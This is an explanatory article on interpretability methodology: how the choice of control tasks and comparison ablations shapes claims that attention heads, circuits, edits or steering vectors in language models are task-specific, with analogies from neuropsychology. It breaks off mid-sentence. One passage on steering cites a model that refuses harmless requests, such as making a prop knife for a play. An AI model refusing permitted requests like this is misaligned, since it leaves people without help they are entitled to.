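# How the choice of control tasks shapes claims that a mechanism in a language model is task-specific

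## What it means to say that a mechanism serves one task

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks, now often large language models. Many of its findings link one part of a model, or one change to it, to one task. Researchers have reported attention heads that copy the right name to the end of a sentence, edits that replace a single fact, and directions in a model's activations that make refusals more or less frequent. They often also claim that the part does nothing else, or that the change leaves the rest of the model as it was. They call this property specificity, and they test it by measuring the model's performance on other tasks that they choose themselves.

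An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) or activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). The target task is the task, fact or behaviour that the intervention should affect. A control task is another task that researchers measure to see whether it stays the same, and a collateral effect is an unintended change outside the target task. "Control task" has a different meaning in research on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes by giving each word a random label that only the probe itself could learn, then comparing the probe's accuracy on these labels with its accuracy on the real ones.

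### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. The input is a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for each possible next token. At every token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token, and each layer of the model adds something to it:

stream after layer *n* = token representation + everything that the attention heads and MLP blocks of layers 1 to *n* have added

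Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this additive form lets researchers split the computation into contributions from separate parts.

An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the residual stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the stream at that position into a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original length. Each number in the longer list is a neuron.

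Circuit researchers commonly treat attention heads and whole MLP blocks as a model's components, which is a coarse division. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) had between 234 and 1,188 components, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Even a neuron can respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, so some researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Each direction is a feature, and many features are easier to name than neurons are.

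To find out what a unit does, researchers ablate it, or switch it off, and see which abilities suffer. The crudest method is to set the unit's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results this way in *Interpretability in the Wild*, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the unit's usual average output, for which zero is an arbitrary substitute. They instead replaced the output with its average over a reference set of sentences. This mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the reference set, so what is switched off depends on the choice of set. Their reference sentences had the same grammar as the originals but unrelated names, so an ablated attention head could still convey that a name comes next, but not which name.

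Any ablation also removes some of the model's capacity. A comparison intervention, a random or matched change of equal size, shows how much damage to expect from that loss alone. Li and Subramani, for example, drew random components from outside the circuit they were testing, matching the circuit's number of components and its mix of heads and MLP blocks.

### Four practices and what each calls specific

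Circuit discovery looks for a small set of units and their connections that is responsible for a behaviour. It begins with a task, which *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines as a dataset of inputs and answers together with a score. Researchers typically run the model on a prompt and on an altered version with a different answer, replace one unit's activations in the first run with those from the second, and measure how much the score changes. The units with the largest effects form the circuit. Wang and colleagues studied sentences that name two people and stop just before saying which of them receives something. For example, the right next word after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". They traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads. Calling a circuit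 specific means claiming that its units matter for this task and not for others.

Knowledge editing replaces a fact in a trained model by changing a small share of its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, reported that MLP blocks in the middle layers hold such facts, and that an edit there could carry over to new wordings without affecting other subjects. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give the example of an edit after which the model places Watts Humphrey at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead of the Illinois Institute of Technology. Researchers call an edit specific, or local, if it preserves all other knowledge. Liu and colleagues define specificity as the similarity between the model's behaviour before and after the edit on an unrelated query,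 regardless of whether its original answer was true.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain training data without retraining the model from scratch. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026), the forget set is the data to remove, the retain set is the rest, and the ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. The usual method approximates this by minimising a forget loss plus a weighted loss on retained data. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) reserves the term for methods that aim at that retrained model, which excludes methods that only change outputs. Specificity can therefore be judged against either the original model or the retrained one. The retrained model would also lack anything else that it could have learned only from the forget set, so losing that knowledge may be correct even if it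 looks like collateral damage when compared with the original model. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, take the simpler view that the retain set is the knowledge that should stay unchanged. This includes every fact outside the target, so nobody can list it in full.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. A common method averages the activations on examples of a wanted behaviour, subtracts the average on examples of an unwanted one, and adds a multiple of the difference (the steering vector) to the residual stream. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call steering specific if it alters only the intended property. In one of their cases, a model refuses harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should stop these refusals without affecting the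 model's refusal of dangerous requests. But all later components take their input from the residual stream, so nothing in the procedure confines the effect to one behaviour.

In editing and unlearning, researchers choose controls twice. The second term of the training objective penalizes changes in how the model handles one sample of other data, and the later test uses another sample. A method can look specific because the two samples are alike.

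### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A part is necessary for a task if removing it hurts the task, and sufficient if it can do the task alone. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores for a set of units *S* and a behaviour *B*:

- Necessity = 1 − (performance on *B* with *S* ablated ÷ normal performance on *B*)
- Sufficiency = performance on *B* with everything except *S* ablated ÷ normal performance on *B*

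Neither formula refers to any other task, and neither do the three criteria by which Wang and colleagues judged their circuit: that it does the task as well as the whole model, contains all the units the model uses for the task, and contains no irrelevant ones. Shi and colleagues put six published circuits through stricter statistical tests. The two that programmers had written into a model by hand passed all three idealised tests. Of the four found in trained models, one passed two, one passed one, and the other two, including the name circuit, passed none. Even a circuit that passed every test could be equally important for many other tasks.

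The first MLP block of GPT-2 small shows how a component can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out MLP blocks one at a time, the model still did well at completing sentences with the right name, except when they removed the first block. That block therefore passes the necessity test for picking the right name. But hardly anyone would call it a name-picking block, since a part so close to the input presumably matters for most of what the model does. Li and Subramani raise the general worry that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for all of them.

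A part can contribute to a task without being necessary for it. Wang and colleagues found heads that copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads that do so only when the regular ones are removed. Ablating the regular heads therefore understates what they normally contribute. Redundancy can also hide the backup heads, since, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes, a unit may affect the behaviour only once the main circuit is removed. An ablation measures how the model performs without a part, which can differ from what the part does in the intact model.

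The third score that Barez and colleagues propose measures specificity. It divides the size of the effect on the target by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and on a set of "relevant control behaviours". A value near 1 means that almost all of the measured effect is on the target. The formula rightly counts improvements on other tasks as well as losses, because a specific intervention should cause neither. It does not specify which behaviours are relevant.

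### The table of effects

All four practices fit into one table. Each row is an intervention, each column is a task, and each cell is the intervention's effect on that task. Comparison interventions are extra rows, and control tasks are extra columns. The table below uses invented numbers for the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when researchers ablate one attention head of a model.

| Head ablated | Addition | French translation | Capital cities | Subtraction | Multiplication | Copying a phone number | Sorting years |
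|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head X | 40 | 1 | 2 | 38 | 35 | 37 | 34 |
| Head Y | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Random head | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Calling a part "specific" to a task can mean two things. It can mean that the part serves only that task, in which case every other cell in the part's row of the table should be near zero. It can also mean that the task depends only on that part, which is a claim about the task's column. Head Y is specific to addition in the first sense, at least on these seven tasks, but not in the second, because ablating head X damages addition even more. A part can also be specific in only the second sense, if a task depends on it alone but many other tasks need it too. For someone who wants to delete an ability, the column helps show whether removing the part will be enough, and the row helps show which other abilities will be damaged.

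Papers do not always make clear which claim their measures test. Li and Subramani's specificity gap compares the losses on one task when different circuits are ablated. In a table with a row for each ablated circuit and a column for each task, those losses all fall in one column. A dissociation, in which damage impairs one task and spares another, compares cells in one row. Column comparisons can also miss the role of parts, or combinations of parts, that nobody ablated. This matters because backup heads can take over when other heads are ablated.

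The claim that a mechanism serves only one task covers every task the model can do, including tasks nobody measured. The claim is refuted if disabling the mechanism hurts performance on even one control task, but it remains open however many controls are unaffected. How strongly an unaffected control supports the claim depends on how closely it resembles the target task. If the target is addition, subtraction is a near control because it requires a similar skill, and French translation is a far control. If the addition questions were multiple choice, multiple-choice questions about capital cities would be a format-matched control, posed and scored in the same way but with different content.

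Suppose that a researcher measures only the first three columns for head X. The drop is 40 points on addition and almost none on translation or capitals, so the specificity score is 40 ÷ 43, or 0.93, and "addition head" seems a fair name. A colleague adds subtraction and multiplication, the score falls to 0.34, and the head becomes an "arithmetic head". A third person adds copying phone numbers and sorting years, neither of which involves a calculation. The score is now 0.21, and the best description is a head that matters wherever there are numerals. Neither the head nor the earlier measurements have changed. The third label might need revising too. If the head turned out not to matter for numbers spelled out as words, "digits" would be better than "numbers".

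Adding a control task cannot raise this score, because the size of an effect is never negative. Any published value is therefore an upper limit on the score that a longer list of controls would give. The mean loss over the control tasks, however, can rise or fall as controls are added. For head X, it is 1.5 points with two controls and 24.5 with all six. Adding twenty far controls that lose one point each would reduce the mean to 6.4, although the loss on subtraction would still be 38 points.

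## What can be inferred when damage impairs one task and spares another

Brain researchers drew conclusions from damage long before language models existed, and they still disagree about how much it can show. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the method on a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a detailed simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console. They removed the processor's 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing some of the others stopped only one game.

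Jonas and Kording do not doubt that damaging certain transistors stops only Donkey Kong, but they consider it grossly misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each transistor does one small job in a simple circuit, such as a circuit that adds binary digits, and any program that relies on that job needs the transistor. Space Invaders and Pitfall still run because they happen not to rely on that job, but the same damage could stop another game that does.

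Testing more games would show that the label is false, but not what the transistor does. Each game combines many operations, and two games can differ in any of them. Jonas and Kording suggest that the removals would have told them more if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. Most tasks that researchers give to language models also combine several operations. To answer an addition question, a model has to read numerals, recognise what the question asks for, add, and write digits.

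The result is still useful to someone who wants to disable Donkey Kong on a console that will only ever run these three games, because it identifies a transistor to remove. But the fact that removing the transistor stops Donkey Kong and spares the other two games does not show that its function is specific to Donkey Kong.

### From damage to separate mechanisms

If damaging a transistor stops only one game, the result is a single dissociation. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the standard treatment of such results to the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. In 1955 Teuber discussed the finding that damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Davies separates two questions about this finding. The localisation question is whether other brain areas also matter for this ability, which can be checked by reading down a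 column in the table of effects. The dedication question is whether the temporal lobes matter for anything else, which can be checked by reading across a row.

For a part P and two tasks, A and B, the argument from a single dissociation runs as follows:

1. Damage to P impairs A.
2. The same damage spares B.
3. If B needed P, the damage would have impaired B as well.
4. So A needs P and B does not.

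Step 3 is the weak one, because B may need P but depend on it less, and so survive the damage. Davies cites the psychologist Karl Lashley, who reported in 1930 that damage to more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of up to 50%. This difference gives no reason to think that rats have a separate region for difficult mazes.

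Teuber therefore wanted a second case of damage with the reverse effect. The two cases together make a double dissociation, which adds three steps:

5. Damage to another part, Q, impairs B and spares A.
6. If damage to P had impaired A only because A is the more fragile task, damage to Q, which was enough to impair B, would have impaired A too.
7. So each task needs something that the other does not.

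Two patients show how such evidence can test a model. In the 1960s the leading model of memory held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. After brain surgery, the patient HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory, which fitted the model. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits yet learned new material normally, which conflicted with it. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard of KF's case, he said it was theoretically impossible. The case led researchers towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store.

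Davies lists three assumptions that psychologists make when they reason from patients to the healthy mind. They assume that the mind consists of partly independent components, that damage removes components without adding new ones, and that all healthy minds have the same layout. Ablation studies can do without the last assumption, since every ablation can start from a copy of the same model. The other two are less secure. That a model has partly independent components is often what a study sets out to show. An ablated model gains no new components, but it can enter states that never occurred in training. For this reason, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, treat the effects of damage as a stress test of the model rather than a record of what a part normally does.

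### Dissociations without separate systems

Even if these assumptions hold, a double dissociation can occur between two tasks that share almost all their machinery. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines two tasks that share everything except one tiny part each, so that damage to either part impairs only the task that uses it. Suppose that a model uses the same 200 attention heads for both tasks, plus one extra head for each. Ablating the extra heads in turn could give a perfect double dissociation. Step 7 would be true, because each task needs something the other does not, but it would be wrong to conclude that the tasks run on separate systems.

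Food allergies can produce a double dissociation, in which one person can eat peanuts but not prawns and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. The same system digests both foods, and only some of the chemical processes differ. But an observer who knew nothing of anatomy might infer from the allergies that people have a separate system for digesting each food.

In two of Chater's other cases, even step 7 is false. A javelin thrower and a shot-putter both get blisters from too much practice, but in different places, so the first can still put the shot and the second can still throw the javelin. Yet both events use the whole hand and differ only in how hard they press on each part of it.

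The other case depends on backup routes. People normally stand up and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures the right hand can no longer write but can pick fruit with the left, while someone who injures both legs can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. This double dissociation arises only because the left hand can replace the right for picking fruit and a chair can replace the legs for writing. The backup heads in GPT-2 small could have the same effect. If a control task has a backup for a head and the target task has none, ablating that head will impair only the target, even though the head normally contributes to both.

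A researcher can look directly for parts of a model that two tasks share, which a psychologist cannot do with a patient. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, extracted circuits for linguistic and arithmetic tasks from five models and compared them. They also varied how far the tasks shared a vocabulary and a sentence structure. Whether two tasks belonged to the same domain explained most of the similarity between their circuits. This is better evidence of largely separate mechanisms than a double dissociation alone, because the comparison would have revealed a large shared core if the circuit-finding method had detected one.

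### When tasks need different amounts of the same thing

Shallice, whose analysis Davies follows, uses the term "resource artefact" for a dissociation that arises because one task needs more of a shared system than the other. Suppose task A needs at least 40% of a shared resource and task B needs at least 80%. If damage leaves 50%, B fails and A is unaffected, although no part of the system serves B alone. Lashley's simple maze may have been like task A, and his complex maze like task B.

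Damage to this resource can never spare B while impairing A. With at least 80% of the resource both tasks work, between 40% and 80% only A works, and below 40% neither does. A double dissociation would therefore rule out this explanation. But when performance declines gradually, as it often does, one resource can produce what looks like a double dissociation. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) describes two hypothetical patients with 75% and 30% of a resource left. Performance on one task falls in proportion to the resource. Performance on the other hardly changes until about 30% of the resource is gone, and then drops steeply. The scores in this table are invented to fit that description.

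| | Resource left | Proportional task | Late-falling task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 75% | 75 | 98 |
| Patient 2 | 30% | 30 | 10 |

Patient 1 does better on the late-falling task and patient 2 does better on the proportional one, yet they differ only in how much of one resource they have lost. The columns give this away, since patient 1 beats patient 2 on both tasks. Shallice's remedy is to require a crossover between the patients, so that each beats the other on one task. A single resource cannot produce a crossover if having less of it never helps. Write *f*(*r*) for performance on a task when an amount *r* of the resource remains. Then for every task:

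if *r*₁ ≥ *r*₂, then *f*(*r*₁) ≥ *f*(*r*₂)

If performance on every task depends on a single resource, a patient with more of it must do at least as well on each task as a patient with less. Researchers studying language models should therefore compare the two ablations on each task, as well as the two tasks under each ablation.

A crossover rules out a single shared resource, but two shared resources can still produce one. Davies describes a system in which both tasks use two modules, M1 and M2. Suppose task A needs 80% of M1 and 40% of M2, while task B needs 40% of M1 and 80% of M2. Reducing M1 to 50% stops only A, and reducing M2 to 50% stops only B. This is a complete double dissociation with a crossover, although neither module is specific to either task. More severe damage would reveal the sharing, because reducing either module to 30% stops both tasks. An ablation study that varies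 the severity of the damage can therefore detect shared modules that a study at one severity would miss.

The crossover argument also assumes that losing a resource never improves performance on a task, but this is not guaranteed in an ablated model. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) favour a stricter pattern, the reversed association, which John Dunn and Kim Kirsner analysed in 1988. In this pattern, scores on two tasks rise and fall together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. This is enough to infer that there are at least two processes, but not that either serves only one task.

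### Tests that react unequally to the same damage

Tests also differ in how strongly they respond to damage. This problem arose in research on schizophrenia. Patients did worse than healthy people on almost every kind of task, so researchers looked for the tasks on which patients did especially badly. Chapman and Chapman (1973), in *Problems in the measurement of cognitive deficit*, argued that most such studies had not dealt with a simple artefact. If someone with a general deficit takes two tests, the more reliable test will show the larger deficit. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), they added that the largest gaps appear on tests with high reliability and high variance, which tend to consist of moderately difficult questions.

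A small calculation shows why difficulty matters. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Suppose an ablation divides these odds by three for every question of every kind.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 2 |
| 60% | 33% | 27 |
| 5% | 2% | 3 |

Completely general damage can look highly selective if accuracy started at 60% on the target questions and 99% on the control questions.

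The small loss from a starting score of 99% is a ceiling effect, and the small loss from 5% is a floor effect. Multiple-choice questions have a higher floor because random guessing among four options gives 25%. If the intact model scores 30% on such a control task, it will lose only about 5 points even if the ability behind the task disappears. A stable score on that control is therefore almost no evidence that the damage spared that ability.

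The Chapmans recommended matching the two tests in advance, using only healthy people. The tests should have the same reliability and score distribution, and their questions should have the same mean, variance and distribution of difficulty. Equal average accuracy is not enough. For example, an intact model could score about 60% on each of two tests whose questions differ in difficulty. On the first, it has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. On the second, it has a 99% chance on six questions in ten and a 1% chance on the rest. After the damage in the table, the model would score 33% on the first test and 58% on the second.

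Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, gave the same warning about any study that compares an experimental task with a control task. The warning also applies to ablations, and is hard to act on when the two tasks have different kinds of score. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports an attempt to test whether damage to single heads and blocks harms comprehension and production differently in language models. The researchers used graded scores instead of right-or-wrong ones and controlled for how far each ablation shifted the model's next-token probabilities. They still withdrew their index for individual heads and blocks, because the two scores had no common scale. They also withdrew an overall measure of how closely the two kinds of damage were linked, because a term shared by both scores explained the result.

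### Dissociations as evidence and not proof

Critics have used such problems to argue that double dissociations mean little. Davies replies that these critics are attacking a rule of inference that researchers never really relied on. Davies notes that there are influential papers with titles such as Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003) but none called "What can we infer from evidence?", even though in psychology, as in any other science, evidence does not logically entail the theory that explains it.

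On this view, a double dissociation supports separate mechanisms if they explain it better than the alternatives do, given everything else researchers know about the system. KF's case was persuasive because the leading model of memory could not explain it and a model with two routes could. Chater's position is similar. He rejects double dissociation as a general method for finding the parts of the mind, but accepts that even a single dissociation can count heavily against theories that cannot reproduce it. For example, some people with brain damage can still read familiar words but not invented ones, a pattern that certain network models of reading have trouble reproducing.

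Researchers still disagree about how plausible the alternatives are in a particular case, but computer models have made some of them more plausible. Roll and colleagues point out that David Plaut and Tim Shallice had already produced crossed deficits in 1993 by damaging small neural networks that had no separate modules.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a double dissociation in current models. The researchers tested six models on 46 tasks and looked for the neurons that each task depended on most. Ablating neurons selected for one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models then made grammatical errors while their reasoning stayed largely intact. Ablating neurons selected for physical reasoning caused the models to reach wrong conclusions, but their sentences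 remained well formed.

A difference in difficulty alone would not easily explain this, because each kind of damage spared what the other impaired. The result is good evidence that language and physical reasoning depend on partly different neurons. It is also evidence against task-specific neurons, at least for language, since the neurons selected for one language task mattered for others. It does not rule out Chater's first case, because when the researchers compared the neurons behind different tasks, they counted only the top 0.1% as selective. The domains could still share much of the rest of the network.

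### Comparing targeted damage with random damage

Some tasks are easier to disrupt than others, so researchers need to measure the effect of a comparison intervention on both the target task and a control task. The basic design has four cells: they ablate either the target part or a random part of the same size, and they record the loss on each task. Write *L*(part, task) for the loss in percentage points. The four-cell contrast is:

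[*L*(target part, target task) − *L*(random part, target task)] − [*L*(target part, control task) − *L*(random part, control task)]

The first bracket is the harm to the target task from removing the target part, minus the harm from random damage. The second is the same difference for the control task. The table gives invented losses for three models, with addition as the target task and translation as the control.

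| | Addition, target part | Addition, random part | Translation, target part | Translation, random part | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 26 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 35 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 40 | 10 | 38 | 8 | 0 |

For model 1, the contrast is (40 − 10) − (12 − 8) = 26 points, which suggests that the part matters more for addition than for translation. The targeted ablation does the same harm in model 2 as in model 1, so a study without random ablations could not tell the two models apart. But addition in model 2 is so fragile that removing a random part lowers the score by 35 points. In model 3, removing the part harms addition much more than removing a random part does, but the difference is just as large for translation, so the part is important but not specific to addition.

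Random ablations can rule out the possibility that any damage of the same size would have had the same effect on the target task, but they cannot show that the part being studied serves only that task. The same is true of a comparison with size-matched random circuits if researchers measure only the target task.

Several recent studies of language models test parallels with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and ungrammatically, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, trained copies of a model on transcripts from each group and ranked the model's units by how much they contributed to this training. Disabling up to 2% of the units, starting with the highest-ranked,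 lowered scores on a clinical test of aphasia more than random damage of the same size did.

So the chosen units matter for language. But in the model with an ordinary transformer design, the scores after Broca-targeted and Wernicke-targeted damage soon converged at a similar low level. In a model that divides its MLP blocks into separate "experts", Wernicke-targeted damage lowered the score faster, but on a single overall score this is a difference in severity, not a dissociation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues print sample answers that do differ in kind, with very short replies after one type of damage and irrelevant ones after the other, but these come from only one question.

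*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search of 11 models for sets of attention heads whose removal would make an answer resemble a chosen type of aphasia. Each answer either retold Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich, and a trained classifier judged the type. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 settings. When the researchers gave the damaged models other prompts, only one of 184 answers from models with Broca or Wernicke damage showed the intended type. The damage was still broad, since the damaged models answered a median of 4 out of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions correctly, compared with 8.5 when intact.

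The search added heads until the classifier gave the desired verdict on one answer, so the correct verdict on that answer is unsurprising. Only results on the other prompts could show whether the heads were related to a type of aphasia in general. Removing the direction associated with a lesion from the model's activations undid 53 of the 54 lesions, but removing a random direction undid 50 or 51, which weakens this second result.

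Ablations of equal size can do different amounts of damage. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed 1% of the weights in six models, choosing weights that were important across English, Chinese and French. They used the models' activations to predict the brain activity of people listening to *The Little Prince*. The ablation reduced the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60%. But in one model it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model in that state has lost most of its abilities, so a loss on any one task is little evidence of what the weights are for.

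Cui and colleagues included random ablations, but acknowledge that these do not fully exclude a general collapse. They propose varying the amount of damage and comparing ablations that harm language modelling equally. Another of their experiments already has a better comparison than random damage. They used one procedure to select the weights most important for English, French and Chinese, then ablated each set in turn. In the model they use as an example, predictions suffered most when the ablated language was the listeners' own. The procedure selected important weights for all three languages, so their importance alone cannot explain this pattern. Ablating the English or French weights also affected predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers, so Chinese alone would have been a lenient control.

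The earlier example with odds shows why the amount of damage matters. Suppose the targeted ablation divides the odds of a correct answer by three on both tasks, and a random ablation of the same size does nothing. If the target task starts at 60% and the control at 99%, the losses are 27 and 2 points, and the contrast is 25. The damage is general, but the contrast makes it look specific to the target task. A random ablation that also divided the odds by three would cause the same losses, and the contrast would be zero.

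Roll and colleagues tried to match damage in this way. They zeroed attention or MLP weights in five small models and classified the faults in more than 112,000 outputs. The two kinds of damage produced different mixtures of faults. To check whether one kind was just more severe, they compared attention and MLP ablations that changed next-token probabilities by similar amounts, then did the same for changes to the residual stream. The mixtures still differed in both comparisons. These checks covered only some of the models and layers, and they note that two ablations can match on such measures and still disrupt the model differently inside.

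A single random ablation is also a poor standard, because it might hit an important part or an unimportant one. Bates and colleagues note that whether a gap between a patient's scores on two tests is unusual depends on how closely those scores are normally correlated. In their samples, the correlations between paired tests ranged from 0.21 to 0.84. If two scores nearly always rise and fall together, even a modest gap is unusual. For a language model, researchers could make a hundred random ablations, measure performance on both tasks after each, and check whether the gap from the targeted ablation lies outside the usual range.

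These refinements all concern the random part, and none helps to choose the control task. In the first table of effects, ablating head X lowered the score by 40 points on addition, 1 on French translation and 38 on subtraction, while ablating a random head lowered it by 1, 0 and 1. The four-cell contrast for head X is therefore (40 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 38 points with translation as the control, and (40 − 1) − (38 − 1) = 2 points with subtraction as the control.

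## Attention heads whose label changes with the control tasks

Published results contain real heads like the invented Head X. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads from six Llama and Qwen models and concluded that abilities such as mathematics and programming depend on a few task-specific heads. They define a task-specific head as one whose removal badly hurts performance on its target task but barely affects unrelated tasks. For some heads, they publish separate scores on as many as thirteen benchmarks, so a reader can ignore some of the scores and work out what label each of these heads would have received if the study had measured fewer tasks.

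### Finding five heads among a thousand

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. The obvious way to find the five that matter most for a task is to ablate each head in turn, keep the worst loss, and repeat, which takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues managed with 100. In each evaluation they switched off a random 2% of the heads, about 20, and recorded the model's accuracy on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems told as short stories. They balanced the random groups so that each head was off in about two of the 100 runs. They then treated the accuracy in each run as a sum:

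accuracy = constant + effects of the heads ablated in that run + error

With 1,024 unknown effects and 100 measurements, many different sets of effects fit equally well. Bair and colleagues assumed that only a few heads matter much, and used a regression called the Lasso, which looks for the effects that minimise

(sum of squared errors) ÷ 2*n* + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the effects)

where *n* is the number of runs and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty pushes most of the estimated effects to zero, and the five most negative ones identify the heads. Adding up the effects means ignoring interactions, so the method may overlook heads with backups.

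Ablating the five heads together lowered accuracy on the full GSM8K benchmark by 23 to 61 points, depending on the model. Bair and colleagues used the average of four general benchmarks as a control: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), ARC Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). This average fell by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the chosen heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41 points and ablating five random heads lowered it by 6, so the number of heads removed does not explain the loss. Replacing the chosen heads' outputs with their averages instead of zero still reduced accuracy by 36 points.

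All four benchmarks are far controls for GSM8K, because they have the model choose between given answers, while GSM8K requires a written solution. Programming would be a nearer control, because it also requires a long and exact piece of writing. But the detailed results don't include the effect of the maths heads on programming, swearing and rhyming, the other abilities in the study. Those numbers would be useful because the published lists of heads can overlap. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the model with the 61-point loss, head 25 of the first layer (L0H25, counting from zero) is one of the five maths heads and also one of the five rhyming heads.

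### Heads that matter for several tasks

The search also returned some heads repeatedly for different tasks. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and measured the effect of removing each one alone. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, for three of them.

| Head removed | Maths | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B, L0H27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |
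| Llama-3.1-8B, L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, L1H31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |

If the study had measured only code and the general benchmarks, L0H27 would have looked like a code head. Its specificity score under Barez and colleagues' formula would be 44.5 ÷ 46.4, or 0.96. Including maths, swearing and rhyming lowers the score to 0.67, almost entirely because of maths. "Universal" doesn't describe this head very well either, since most of the other tasks hardly depend on it.

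L1H29 would look like a nearly perfect maths head if swearing and rhyming were the only controls, but removing it also damages the general benchmark scores. Maths accuracy drops from about 82% to below 1%, and the general average drops from 72% to 34%. The figure of 37.9 understates the general damage. Guessing would score about 31% on those four benchmarks, so the model has lost nearly everything it could lose on both them and maths. Bair and colleagues also read the outputs, which ruled out a problem with calculation. On maths problems the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and on programming tasks it kept writing a function that checks for prime numbers, whatever the question.

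For L1H31, the average of the general benchmarks hides differences between them. Removing this head lowers the score on HellaSwag by 47.8 points and on ARC Challenge by 32.8, but on MMLU by only 0.2. MMLU covers dozens of subjects, so a researcher could easily take it as a sufficient test of general ability. With MMLU as the only control, the head would have seemed specific to maths, because removing it lowers the GSM8K score by 77.2 points.

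Bair and colleagues left the universal heads out of their main results to concentrate on task-specific ones. This makes the small losses on the general benchmarks less surprising, because they had already set aside heads whose removal was known to cause large losses. They also give no numerical threshold for calling a head universal, and a search can only show that a head recurs across the tasks it includes. Still, excluding the universal heads does not explain the whole result. They list at most four such heads per model and publish the effects of each. They found none in Qwen-2.5-3B, where removing the five maths heads lowered the GSM8K score by 32 points and the general benchmark scores by less than one.

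A missing control can also make a useful head look like a defect. In a follow-up, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, looked for up to three heads whose removal improves a task. In one small model, SmolLM3, such a removal raised arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%. To show how training could produce heads like this, they analysed a toy model that learns two tasks at once. *U*, *V* and *W* are each +1 or −1 at random, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed numbers:

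- Task A: the input contains *U* and *V*, and the right output is *bV*
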